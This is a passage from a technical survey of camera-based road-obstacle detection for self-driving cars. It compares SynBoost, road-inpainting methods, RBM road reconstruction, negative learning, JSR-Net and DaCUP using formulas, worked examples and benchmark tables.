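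Multiplication has a more serious weakness. If the segmentation network confidently labels a crate as road, entropy is close to zero, so the product is too, however badly the redrawn image matches the original.

### SynBoost

SynBoost instead uses uncertainty to compensate for noisy patches in the redrawn image. Alongside that image, it computes maps of the softmax entropy H, the softmax distance D and the perceptual difference V, all defined earlier, and scales each map to the range 0 to 1.

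The detector uses the maps twice. First, they guide the discrepancy network, which Di Biase and colleagues call a dissimilarity network. As in the 2019 design, VGG extracts features from the photograph and the redrawn image, and a small network processes the labels. Another small network processes the three maps. At each of four scales, SynBoost merges the features of the photograph, the redrawn image and the labels, then correlates the result with the map features. This directs the comparison towards places where the maps have high values. The final layers use the labels again to preserve information about the classes.

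The maps enter a second time at the end, in a weighted average with the output N of the dissimilarity network:

score = w₁N + w₂H + w₃D + w₄V

Di Biase and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. Invented values for the four pixels in the earlier uncertainty table show how an average differs from a product. Entropy and softmax distance are calculated from the probabilities in that table, with entropy divided by its maximum of 4.25 bits. The average uses equal weights.

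| Pixel | H | D | V | N | H × V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate taken for a car | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Crate broken into a mix | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Crate absorbed into the road | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Edge of a real car | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The product gives the absorbed crate a lower score than the edge of an ordinary car, so any threshold low enough to detect the crate also flags the edge. The average gives the crate a slightly higher score than the edge. The margin is small because softmax distance peaks at the borders of objects, and a smaller weight for D would widen it.

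### Training on void regions

Di Biase and colleagues found three faults in label swapping. It mostly imitates one kind of mistake, in which the network outlines an object neatly but gives it the wrong class. (Some swapped objects receive the label "road", but none breaks up into a mixture of labels.) It trains the comparison on altered hand-drawn maps, but in use the comparison receives maps predicted by a network, with all their irregularities. The false labels are also unrelated to the segmentation network's uncertainty, because the network may be perfectly sure about a car that the training program has relabelled as a bush.

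SynBoost keeps the swapped labels and adds the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies. The segmentation network predicts the labels for these regions, so the errors are ones it actually makes. It may give a whole wheeled bin one wrong label, break it into fragments or merge it with the pavement, and its uncertainty tends to be high in these regions. The dissimilarity network can thus learn when to rely on the uncertainty maps.

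It scores far higher on Fishyscapes than the re-implemented 2019 method. The benchmark has two test sets besides Lost and Found. Static contains Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from another photo collection, and Web contains objects pasted in from the internet.

| Fishyscapes test set | SynBoost AP | SynBoost FPR95 | 2019 method AP | 2019 method FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 43.2% | 15.8% | 5.7% | 48.1% |
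| Static | 72.6% | 18.8% | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Web | 61.3% | 18.9% | 12.5% | 51.3% |

Both detectors use the same segmentation network and generator, so the difference comes from the comparison and its training. SynBoost also does not retrain the segmentation network, which Bogdoll and colleagues consider an advantage of all the redrawing methods described here. One detector that retrained its segmentation network with outlier exposure had a higher AP on Static and Web but labelled the ordinary Cityscapes classes less accurately.

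Di Biase and colleagues then removed parts of SynBoost and tested the remaining system on the public validation images. The values are percentages averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Version | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 |
| Without the final average | 58 ± 9 | 66 ± 8 | 57 ± 6 | 41 ± 12 |
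| Without the uncertainty maps | 39 ± 9 | 64 ± 10 | 38 ± 8 | 51 ± 4 |
| Without the maps or the new training data | 15 ± 5 | 63 ± 12 | 14 ± 4 | 57 ± 11 |
| Re-implemented 2019 method | 6 ± 1 | 48 ± 12 | 8 ± 1 | 63 ± 18 |

The new training data improved AP the most, raising it from 15% to 39% on Lost and Found. Much of SynBoost's advantage therefore depends on the void regions, and using them means giving up training without unknown objects. Guidance from the uncertainty maps added roughly another 19 points.

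The final average had little effect on AP on Lost and Found but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%. Di Biase and colleagues attribute the higher rate to overconfidence in the dissimilarity network, which gives some obstacle pixels very low scores. Catching 95% of the obstacle pixels then requires a threshold so low that it flags much of the image. Averaging in the other maps raises those pixels' scores. When they let the network learn the weights, AP on Lost and Found rose from 55.1% to 59.6%, but FPR95 also rose from 39.6% to 58.6%, so they kept the grid search.

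The quality of the predicted labels and the redrawn image also matters. When SynBoost used a lighter segmentation network and a lighter generator, its AP on the Lost and Found validation images fell from 55.1% to 36.0%. The full version still failed on some scenes that did not look like city streets, on obstacles that blended into the background and on obstacles only a few pixels in size.

### Unfamiliar road surfaces

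None of these additions gives the generator any information about the road surface. The label "road" covers smooth asphalt, gravel and brick, so a generator trained on Cityscapes renders all of them as Cityscapes asphalt. On a gravel track, the photograph and the redrawn image differ across the whole surface, and the discrepancy network has to ignore that difference while still responding to a small box on the track.

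In 2020, Lis and colleagues tested their earlier detector on their own 105 daylight images of more varied roads. Its average precision was 34.5%, compared with 64.4% on the Fishyscapes validation images, whose streets look much like those in Cityscapes. Their new inpainting method scored 84.7% and 87.0% on the same two sets, so the new images were not much harder for every detector.

Lis and colleagues also replaced inpainting with the generator in the new method and retrained the discrepancy network. This version had an AP of 69.9% on the varied roads and 75.6% on the Fishyscapes images. They attribute its lower score on the varied roads to the fact that the generator tends to paint familiar texture, whereas inpainting can copy the texture around the gap. The figures only partly support this, because redrawing trailed inpainting by 14.8 points on the varied roads but also by 11.4 points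 on the familiar ones.

The retrained version of the 2019 detector also redrew roads from labels, yet it scored twice as high as the original on the same images, so the familiar texture of the redrawn roads cannot explain most of the original's poor result. The retrained version's discrepancy network was trained on images with objects pasted onto the road and noise added to imitate rough surfaces, instead of on swapped labels. This change in training therefore probably accounts for more of the improvement on unfamiliar roads than the switch from redrawing to inpainting.

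## Erasing patches of road and filling them in

Inpainting fills a hole in the image using the road surface around it instead of generating the surface from a label. In *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection* (2015), Munawar and Creusot used earlier video frames to help fill small holes in the image of the road. The 2020 method of Lis and colleagues fills much larger holes using only the current frame.

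### Predicting the road from earlier frames

Munawar and Creusot, both at IBM Research in Tokyo, wanted to detect small obstacles on highways from far away. At highway speed, a car may need more than 100 metres to stop even if it brakes at 0.8 g, which they give as the limit for safe braking. They assumed that a road's colour, texture and markings rarely change abruptly between consecutive frames, so recent frames indicate what a missing piece of road should look like.

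Their system slides a square of 50 by 50 pixels over the road, with a hole of 15 by 15 pixels in the middle. At each position it works as follows:

1. Take the pixels x around the hole in the current frame.
2. Search a short memory of earlier frames for the most similar surroundings. The system also has the pixels from the middle of that earlier square.
3. Compute hidden values h that describe how the middle of the earlier square relates to its surroundings, for example that a white line runs straight through.
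4. Apply the same relation to x to predict the pixels y in the hole.
5. Subtract the prediction from the actual pixels and flag large differences.

The relation comes from a gated Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which combinations of x, y and h go together. It assigns every combination an energy E, which should be low for combinations that resemble the training data. Leaving out constant terms,

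−E(y, h; x) = Σ_f (Σᵢ a_if xᵢ) (Σⱼ b_jf yⱼ) (Σₖ c_kf hₖ)

where a, b and c are learned weights and f runs over 200 factors. With 200 hidden values, a separate weight for every combination of surrounding pixel, hole pixel and hidden value would mean more than 100 million weights. The factors reduce this to fewer than 600,000. Munawar and Creusot trained the network on 100,000 squares from 2,000 images of empty road.

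On patterns of road markings, the network's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.915 using one earlier frame, compared with 4.524 for copying the best match from the last 20 frames. Munawar and Creusot prefer to compute the hidden values from an earlier frame because an obstacle that fills much of the hole in the current frame would distort them. For the same reason, they recommend keeping any square that probably contains an anomaly out of the memory.

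There is little evidence that this method detects obstacles. In one demonstration, lane markings disappeared from the difference image as intended, but rarer painted lettering showed up as an anomaly. In another, the system detected a small dummy obstacle added to a video frame. Munawar and Creusot report no miss or false-alarm rates. They acknowledge that the system will miss an anomaly that looks like a common road feature, which might include a pale plank lying along a lane marking. Lis and colleagues say that comparing the road with remembered frames would cause false alarms whenever the car reaches a new surface.

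### Choosing what to erase

Lis and colleagues published their method in a journal in 2024. A revision of the 2020 paper changed the features used for comparison and added tests on RoadObstacle21, but erased the road in the same way.

The method first finds the drivable area using labels predicted by PSP Net. It counts sidewalk pixels as drivable because the network may label an unfamiliar road surface as either road or sidewalk. It also adds back any region that the road completely encloses, such as the gap left by a crate labelled "car" in the middle of the lane. The search area may still exclude a mislabelled crate at the edge of the visible road, or an object tall enough for its top to overlap the background.

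The inpainting program comes from *Free-Form Image Inpainting with Gated Convolution* (2018), which presents it for tasks such as removing distracting objects from photographs. Ordinary convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, treats the blank pixels in a hole as real. Gated convolution learns how much of each feature to pass on at each location, so the program can fill holes of any shape. This helps on roads because Lis and colleagues erase only the drivable pixels in each square, so a hole can have an irregular edge along a kerb or verge.

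Erasing the whole road at once would be simplest, but it would leave the program with no evidence of whether the surface was smooth asphalt, gravel or brick. The program would have to invent a surface, which would differ from the photograph across the entire road, so a crate would no longer stand out.

The holes must therefore be small enough to leave some road around them, but large enough to contain the whole obstacle. If half a crate remains visible at the edge of a hole, the most plausible way to fill the hole is with the other half. Lis and colleagues found that their program could recreate obstacles that were only partly inside the hole.

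The method erases a patch of 200 by 200 pixels in the middle of a 400 by 400 window, leaving a border 100 pixels wide with three times the area of the patch. The window then slides across the road.

### Which obstacles fit inside a hole

Each hole is 200 pixels wide and high, and consecutive holes overlap by 70%, so each starts 60 pixels after the previous one. The nearest hole starting at or before an obstacle's left edge therefore starts less than 60 pixels before that edge, which leaves at least 140 pixels of the hole's width for the obstacle. The same holds for height, so any object of up to 140 by 140 pixels fits entirely inside at least one hole.

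Whether an object between 140 and 200 pixels across fits inside a hole depends on its position. A square object 170 pixels wide fits only if its left edge lies within the first 30 of the 60 pixels between the start of one hole and the start of the next. The same must be true of its top edge in the vertical direction, so the object fits at about a quarter of all positions. An object more than 200 pixels wide or high never fits.

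Each pixel lies in three or four holes along each axis, with an average of 200/60 ≈ 3.3, so the program fills a typical pixel 3.3² ≈ 11 times. For a frame with 810,000 road pixels, the average in RoadObstacle21, it must fill at least 225 holes, one for every 60 by 60 pixels of road. This repeated filling takes most of the 6.9 seconds that the unoptimised version needs per frame.

### Merging the fills

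The method merges the different fills of each pixel into a weighted average. For a pixel at (u, v), the fill from a hole centred at (uⱼ, vⱼ) has the weight

wⱼ = aⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ, with aⱼ = 1 − (2/s) · max(|u − uⱼ|, |v − vⱼ|)

where s is the side of the hole, here 200 pixels, and the sum runs over all the holes that contain the pixel. The value of a is 1 at the centre of a hole and falls to 0 at its edge. Lis and colleagues call the distance in this formula the Manhattan distance, but that would be the sum of the two offsets, whereas the formula takes the larger one.

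A pixel at the centre of one hole also lies inside eight neighbouring holes, whose centres are 60 pixels away horizontally, vertically or both. The next holes out are centred 120 pixels away and do not contain it.

| Holes | Larger offset | a | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central hole | 0 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Eight neighbours | 60 | 0.4 | 0.095 | 0.76 |

With a true Manhattan distance, the four diagonal neighbours would have an offset of 120 pixels and a negative weight.

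Suppose this pixel lies at the centre of a crate 100 pixels wide and high. The central hole covers the whole crate, but each neighbouring hole leaves a strip of it 10 pixels wide visible along at least one side, and the program may use that strip to paint the crate back in. If it did so perfectly in all eight neighbouring holes, the merged image would still keep 76% of the contrast between crate and asphalt at this pixel.

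The result depends on where the crate lies relative to the holes. If its centre is midway between hole centres in both directions, 16 holes contain its central pixel. The four nearest contain the whole crate and carry 70% of the weight at that pixel. For square objects, the next table gives the share of the weight at the centre that comes from holes containing the whole object.

| Width and height of object | Centred on a hole | Centred midway between holes |
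|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 100% | 70% |
| 100 pixels | 24% | 70% |
| 140 pixels | 24% | 70% |
| 170 pixels | 24% | 0% |
| 220 pixels | 0% | 0% |

These shares show how thoroughly the method erases an object in the worst case, since the program will not always paint a partly covered object back. Even a faint remnant of a crate differs from the crate in the photograph. Lis and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles near the edge of a hole contribute to the merged image, and list this among the flaws the comparison must handle.

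### Comparing the photograph with the filled-in road

Inpainting had already helped to detect defects in manufactured materials, where images vary so little that comparing pixels can be enough. This is not enough on roads, where AP on Lost and Found NoKnown fell from 82.3% to 19.6% when Lis and colleagues replaced their discrepancy network with the simple difference in colour values.

The discrepancy network has two streams, one for the photograph and one for the filled-in image. Unlike the 2019 version, it has no stream for predicted labels, so that the method can work with road detectors that do not predict classes. In the revised version, both streams use ResNeXt101, pretrained on ImageNet and with its weights fixed during training, instead of the VGG network used in the original.

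As in the 2019 design, the network compares features at four scales. It computes the correlation at each location p as

c(p) = Σ_d f_d(p) · g_d(p)

Here f_d and g_d are the values of feature d in the photograph and the filled-in image. The sum is large where both images have strong features of the same kind. A final step multiplies the anomaly scores by the road mask, which is 1 inside the drivable area and 0 outside it. The training images are Cityscapes scenes with known objects pasted onto the road.

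These scenes mostly show smooth roads, so rough asphalt could cause false alarms. Pasting adds to the problem because the objects' sharp outlines can train the network to react to any fine detail. Lis and colleagues therefore apply a slight Gaussian blur, over 5 by 5 pixels, to the photograph. They do not blur the filled-in image, because merging the fills already smooths it. If the grain in the example pixel's nine fills were independent, the weighted average would reduce it to about 36% of its strength.

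Removing the blur lowered AP from 91.0% to 87.7% on the 30 practice images for RoadObstacle21 but made almost no difference on Lost and Found, which shows less varied surfaces.

### When part of the road is missing from the mask

The method cannot find an obstacle outside its road mask. To measure the effect of this limit, Lis and colleagues ran the detector with the hand-labelled road outline and again with the outline predicted by PSP Net. The first and last rows below come from the revised version, and the other three come from the original.

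| Test images | AP, labelled road | AP, predicted road | FPR95, labelled road | FPR95, predicted road | Estimated share of obstacle pixels outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found NoKnown | 87.1% | 82.3% | 2.3% | 68.5% | 5.5% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test | 91.3% | 84.8% | 1.0% | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 88.7% | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
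| 105 daylight images | 85.4% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 67.8% | 67.5% | 30.1% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

The last column is a rough calculation. If a share m of the obstacle pixels lies outside the mask and the others keep their scores, recall at every threshold is multiplied by 1 − m, and AP by about the same factor. Comparing the two AP values therefore gives an estimate of m.

This explains why FPR95 gets much worse on some test sets and hardly changes on others. If a share m of the obstacle pixels lies outside the mask, the detector has to catch 0.95 / (1 − m) of those inside it to catch 95% overall. That is 96% when 1% lie outside, which is only slightly harder, and 99% when 4% do. When more than 5% lie outside, no useful threshold is low enough. In the table, FPR95 gets much worse only on the two test sets where the estimated share is above 5%.

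An FPR95 of 68.5% therefore means that the mask left out about one obstacle pixel in twenty, not that the detector would flag two-thirds of the road in normal use. Component-level F1, which does not require 95% recall, fell from 61.1 to 54.0 on the same images.

Lis and colleagues illustrate the problem with an obstacle next to a vehicle's shadow. PSP Net labelled the area as background, so the detector never searched it. The predicted mask did much less harm on RoadObstacle21, probably because Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that are surrounded by road. If PSP Net mislabels such an obstacle, it usually leaves an enclosed gap in the road mask, which the method adds back. However, FPR95 on these images was already 30.1% with the labelled outline, so the detector must give some obstacle pixels very low scores for reasons unrelated to the mask.

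### Would the car avoid what the detector missed?

Lis and colleagues argue that these misses do not compromise safety, because the car will drive only within the road area it has predicted. If the area around the obstacle is not part of that road, the car will not go there. They also expect such misses to become rarer as road detectors improve.

This argument works only if the obstacle detector searches everywhere the car might drive. A planner meets this condition if it uses the same mask or a smaller part of it, such as the mask without the sidewalk. The car will then avoid the obstacle in the shadow, but it will also avoid usable road and might brake for an empty shadow. None of the scores above includes that kind of error.

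The condition fails if the planner gets its information about the road from another source. A stored map, for example, would still show road in the shadow, and the car could plan a path straight through the obstacle. This could easily happen in a car with several sensors. *Detecting Anomalies and Obstacles in Road Scenes* (Lis, 2023) presents single-camera detection as an extra layer of safety in case other sensors are unavailable or fail. While those sensors work, the planner may well use them to find the road, and the road area they give can differ from the one found in the camera image.

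Planners that learn to drive from recorded trajectories may not follow a road mask. *SV-WAM* (2026) notes that such training does not explicitly keep the car within the drivable boundaries, and adds a training penalty for predicted paths that approach or cross them. The penalty makes such paths less likely but does not rule them out.

NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, measures how often this happens. Its drivable-area compliance score checks whether the car's footprint stays within the drivable area during four simulated seconds (*FPD-Drive*, 2026). *SimWAM* (2026) lists scores of 95.2% for ReCogDrive and 94.3% for SGDrive, two recent planners, so roughly one planned path in twenty left the road. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the best planners with direct access to the state of the scene outscored those that relied on sensors, most visibly in drivable-area compliance and progress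 along the route.

NAVSIM uses a map to define the road, so these scores do not measure how often a planner would enter an area that a camera-based detector had not marked as road. But they are a reason to doubt that a learned planner always stays on the road.

The argument also covers only deliberate driving. Lis and colleagues write that a car will not leave the drivable area "of its own accord", but a car can skid or be pushed off its path. The mask also changes from frame to frame, so an area that the road detector leaves out at 80 metres may become part of the road at 40. The obstacle detector would then search it for the first time when a car at highway speed can no longer stop.

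In the original paper, Lis and colleagues assumed that a real car's road detector would perform somewhere between PSP Net and the hand-labelled outline. FPR95 on Lost and Found would then fall between 2.3% and 68.5%.

### Harmless things that disappear

Inpainting removes anything that stands out from the surrounding road, so manholes, cracks and leaves disappear from the filled-in image just as obstacles do. Lis and colleagues rely on the discrepancy network to ignore such features, but it can learn to do so only from examples in its training images.

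Size could help tell leaves from obstacles, but the method does not account for distance. In a later study, Lis and colleagues point out that leaves near the car can cover about as many pixels as a real obstacle far away. They gave a detector a map of how large a one-metre object would appear at each point on the road, which reduced false alarms close to the car.

The inpainting program can introduce differences of its own, and a newer program is not necessarily better at filling in road. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) describes tests of two programs for removing the car's own bonnet from driving images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, often added nonexistent lane markings and inconsistent road texture, even though it was instructed to avoid lane markings. LaMa, a lighter inpainting program, produced plausible road that blended in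 more smoothly. In an obstacle detector, the discrepancy network would have to ignore the differences created by invented lane markings.

Neighbouring video frames can make the filling more consistent. *MagicRoad* (2025) uses video inpainting to remove vehicles and pedestrians from street recordings and reconstruct the road surface, because filling each frame separately causes errors that build up over the sequence. This helps most with moving traffic, since other frames may show the road that a passing car was hiding. It helps less with a crate lying still in the lane, which hides the same piece of road in every frame until the recording car has almost reached it.

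### Large objects that stay

The size of the holes implies that the method works less well on large objects, though Lis and colleagues do not list this among its limits. When a hole lies entirely within a large object, only that object surrounds the hole, so the program fills it with more of the same. The largest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 77,435 pixels, nearly twice the area of a hole. The discrepancy network was not trained on such cases either, because none of the objects pasted into its training images covers more than 5,000 pixels.

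How much this matters on the road depends on distance. An object one metre wide and z metres away spans about f/z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The later study reports an f of 2,265 for Cityscapes, which gives the following limits.

| Distance | Pixels per metre | Always fits inside a hole, up to | Never fits, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 453 | 0.31 m | 0.44 m |
| 10 m | 227 | 0.62 m | 0.88 m |
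| 20 m | 113 | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |
| 50 m | 45 | 3.1 m | 4.4 m |

A sofa two metres wide never fits inside a hole at 20 metres but always fits beyond about 32 metres, provided it is no taller than it is wide. Braking at 0.8 g from 50 km/h takes about 12 metres, not counting the distance covered while reacting, so a car in town would usually have had a chance to detect the sofa before it became too large for the holes. The limit is more serious when an obstacle first becomes clearly visible at close range, for example just after a corner. Lis and colleagues plan to adapt the size of the holes to the distance, with larger holes close to the car, where objects look biggest.

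## Reconstructing only the road, and using inpainting to check alarms

The erasing method cannot remove an obstacle larger than its holes. A program that can reconstruct only road avoids this problem, since it should fail to reproduce a sofa at any distance. Creusot and Munawar presented an early detector of this kind in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction* (2015), the same year as their inpainting method. They chose a camera because radar and laser sensors lack the range and resolution to find small objects far ahead.

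### A small code for patches of road

Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network with one layer of visible values v for the pixels and one layer of hidden values h for the code. The gated machine in their inpainting method links three groups of values, whereas this simpler one links two. Leaving out the terms for single values, its energy is

−E(v, h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢ hⱼ

Training adjusts the weights w so that ordinary road patches have low energy. For their 2019 comparison, Lis and colleagues re-implemented the detector with the original settings. It works as follows:

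1. Cut the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, starting a new patch every 6 pixels.
2. Compute 20 hidden values for each patch.
3. Rebuild the patch from those 20 values.
4. Use the difference between the patch and its reconstruction as the anomaly score.

A colour patch of this size contains 192 values, so the code is about a tenth as large. It can represent a smooth grey surface that gets slightly lighter towards one side. The printed label on a bottle needs patterns that the network never learned from empty road, so the network should reconstruct it poorly.

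Rough surfaces such as gravel are also reconstructed badly, because twenty values cannot record the position of every light and dark grain in a patch. Lis and colleagues noted in 2020 that the approach does not address textured roads. This small road autoencoder is the one that did badly on Road Anomaly in the 2019 comparison. Using small patches probably causes missed obstacles too, because a patch from the middle of a smooth grey box may look just like asphalt.

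### Why a larger code is no solution

A larger code could describe gravel, but also obstacles. Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning*. They trained an autoencoder with 500 hidden values on images of 784 pixels, leaving out every 3 and 5. The network still reproduced 3s and 5s fairly accurately, as well as random shapes that were not digits.

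Their remedy, negative learning, alternates two kinds of training on the same weights. In the positive phase, the network reduces its squared error on normal images x. In the negative phase, it increases its squared error on anomalies y:

positive phase: minimise Σ (x̂ − x)²

negative phase: maximise Σ (ŷ − y)²

When the anomalies were 3s and 5s, the network began to turn them into similar shapes it could still draw. It still reproduced 8s and 6s well, although these share many strokes with 3s and 5s. It also stopped reproducing the random shapes, which had not appeared in either phase. This is encouraging for detecting road obstacles, because it suggests that a network can learn to fail on unfamiliar things without being shown an example of each.

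Munawar and colleagues then switched to grey patches of road from a Japanese highway video, using 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as the anomalies. With ordinary training, the AUROC stayed around 0.875, because as the network got better at copying the road, it also got better at copying the photographs. Negative learning raised the AUROC to about 0.96. But the test anomalies came from the same photo collection as the training anomalies, and none of them were objects lying on a road.

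Munawar and colleagues point out that the method needs normal images that vary less than the anomalies, so it would not work if CIFAR-10 photographs were treated as normal and road as the anomaly. Road surfaces meet this condition much better than whole street scenes do.

### JSR-Net

*Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021) combines a very small code with a penalty for reconstructing anything except road. Its detector, JSR-Net, extends an existing segmentation network, DeepLabV3, with a decoder that turns a code back into an image. DeepLabV3 was trained on Cityscapes beforehand and its weights were then kept fixed, so adding the detector does not make the labels for known classes worse.

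The decoder starts from features inside the segmentation network rather than from pixels. These features have one sixteenth of the image's width and height. A pooling block gathers information from several distances around each location and compresses it into four numbers. Four decoder stages then each double the width and height, which brings the reconstruction to the size of the photograph.

Each set of four numbers represents a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 colour values. This is a much tighter bottleneck than the Boltzmann machine's. But the features already summarise texture and surroundings, so each number can carry more useful information.

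JSR-Net also has no fixed window that an obstacle must fit into. Vojir and colleagues present this as an advantage over the erasing method, and report that JSR-Net detected objects from small bottles to a truck tyre.

### Comparing structure instead of brightness

To compare the photograph with the reconstruction, JSR-Net uses the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two windows u and v of 11 by 11 pixels, taken from the same place in the two images,

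SSIM(u, v) = (2μ_u μ_v + c₁)(2σ_uv + c₂) / ((μ_u² + μ_v² + c₁)(σ_u² + σ_v² + c₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pixel values in a window. The covariance σ_uv is high when light and dark spots fall in the same places in both windows. The constants c₁ = 0.01² and c₂ = 0.03² keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. JSR-Net averages SSIM over the colour channels. Identical windows score 1 and windows with unrelated patterns score close to 0, so the reconstruction error is 1 − SSIM.

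Some invented windows show how this differs from squared error. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and SD is the standard deviation.

| Window | Mean, photograph and rebuilt | SD, photograph and rebuilt | Correlation | Mean squared error | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, rebuilt too bright | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0105 | 0.11 |
| Grey box, rebuilt as asphalt | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.05 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.89 |
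| Gravel, rebuilt as smooth road | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0 | 0.0068 | 0.88 |

Squared error is larger for the change in brightness than for the box, while SSIM is barely affected by the brightness and responds to the box. This agrees with tests by Vojir and colleagues, in which replacing SSIM with squared distance lowered average AP from 82.9% to 69.5% and doubled FPR95 from 5.1% to 10.2%. But SSIM does not help with the gravel, because the error is as large as for the box if the decoder loses the grain.

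### A loss that punishes faithful copies

The reconstruction loss applies the idea of negative learning to SSIM:

L_R = (1 / 2|M_r|) Σ max(0, 1 − SSIM − ξ) · M_r + (1 / 2|M_a|) Σ max(0, SSIM − ξ) · M_a

The mask M_r is 1 on road pixels and 0 elsewhere, M_a is 1 on all other labelled pixels, and |M| is the number of pixels in a mask. The tolerance ξ is 0.001. The formula is from a 2023 follow-up. The 2021 paper swaps the two SSIM terms, which would reward the opposite of what its text describes.

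The first term is near zero when the decoder reproduces the road almost perfectly, and the second when its output doesn't resemble the rest of the photograph. A decoder that copies the whole image with an SSIM of 0.9 has a loss of ½ · 0.099 + ½ · 0.899, or about 0.50. One that reaches 0.9 on the road but only 0.1 elsewhere has a loss of about 0.10. Training therefore favours the second decoder, even though it reproduces the full image far less accurately.

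Cars, buildings and sky all count as anomalies in this loss, so JSR-Net has plenty of negative examples without needing any real unknown obstacles. It is also trained on images with random polygons pasted onto the road, and without them average AP falls to 60.9%.

A high score from JSR-Net therefore means "not road", not necessarily "unknown". Shoeb and colleagues observe that looking only inside a known road area turns the task into separating foreground from background, and they list JSR-Net among the methods that make use of this. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) also describes it as less general than some other detectors because it models the road surface explicitly. This matters little for checking whether a lane is clear, since a car in the lane is an obstacle too.

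### Combining the error with the predicted labels

In the last step, JSR-Net combines the reconstruction error with the 19 logits from the segmentation network. Two small convolution layers turn these 20 maps into two, one for road and one for anomaly, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. The total loss is L_R plus the cross-entropy for this two-class decision.

Vojir and colleagues tested each part on four sets of images, counting only the road area. The sets were Lost and Found, the Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found images, Road Anomaly, and the 105 daylight images from the 2020 erasing study. Because the first two sets overlap, some images count twice in the averages.

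| Version | Average AP | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation output alone | 31.9% | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction error alone | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| The two multiplied together | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Trained combination, without L_R | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| Full JSR-Net | 82.9% | 5.1% |

Either source of evidence is weak alone, but simply multiplying the two works much better. Training the combination without L_R adds little more. In that version, the decoder doesn't have to reconstruct road and can produce any image that helps with the final decision, yet it still reached 79.1% AP. Adding L_R, which makes the decoder reconstruct road and fail elsewhere, raised AP by another 3.8 points but did not improve FPR95.

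JSR-Net's performance depends little on the quality of its segmentation network. Vojir and colleagues compared two versions of the network with the same design but different training. Their mean overlap with the correct Cityscapes labels was 51.6% and 66.1%, but JSR-Net's average AP was 82.9% with the first and 83.7% with the second. JSR-Net takes most of its input from features inside the network, whereas methods that redraw the scene from predicted labels depend much more on those labels being right.

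The improvement over the Boltzmann machine is large on every test set. Both detectors use a single camera image, and the scores again cover only the road.

| Test images | RBM AP | RBM FPR95 | JSR-Net AP | JSR-Net FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 13.1% | 85.3% | 79.4% | 3.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 11.4% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 2.7% |
| Road Anomaly | 47.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 12.6% |
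| 105 daylight images | 17.7% | 87.2% | 73.9% | 1.7% |

The Boltzmann machine's AP on Lost and Found is only 13.1%, even though its AUROC on the same road areas looked respectable at 0.86.

JSR-Net still raises false alarms on thin structures such as long cracks and lane markings. The segmentation output may not help much here, because a network that labels a crate "road" gives it the same label as a crack. Vojir and colleagues also saw worse results with heavily compressed images and dirty windscreens. AP was only 28.1% on RoadObstacle21, which has more varied surfaces.

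### Learning several kinds of road

JSR-Net did not benefit from more varied training images. In *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, Vojíř and Matas (2023) retrained it with BDD100K, which has about four times as many driving images as Cityscapes. Average AP on the four test sets barely changed, going from 83.7% to 83.5%. They attribute this to the bottleneck being too simple to represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at the same time.

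Their own detector, DaCUP (Detection of anomalies as Consistent Unpredictable Patches), keeps the frozen segmentation network, the decoder and the SSIM loss, but changes the code. It gives each location in the image an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in an abstract space. Training arranges this space with triplets of locations: a starting point a, a road location p and a location n that shows something else. Apart from a smaller term that regulates directions, the loss is

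L_tri = (1/|T|) Σ max(0, ‖e_a − e_p‖ − ‖e_a − e_n‖ + m)

where e is the embedding of a location, T is the set of triplets and m is a margin. The loss for a triplet reaches zero once n is farther from a than p is, by at least m.

For p, DaCUP chooses a road location whose embedding is already close to that of a. The embedding of a gravel patch therefore has to stay near those of other gravel patches but need not move towards those of asphalt, so the road class can form several separate clusters.

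To test this on rougher surfaces, Vojíř and Matas assembled a collection named Obstacle Track+. The score on this collection is the average of two scores, one for the 105 daylight images and one for a set built from RoadObstacle21 and its 30 practice images. They labelled the benchmark's test images themselves. The next table compares JSR-Net's bottleneck with the learned embedding on Obstacle Track+.

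| Training images | JSR-Net AP | JSR-Net FPR95 | Embedding AP | Embedding FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
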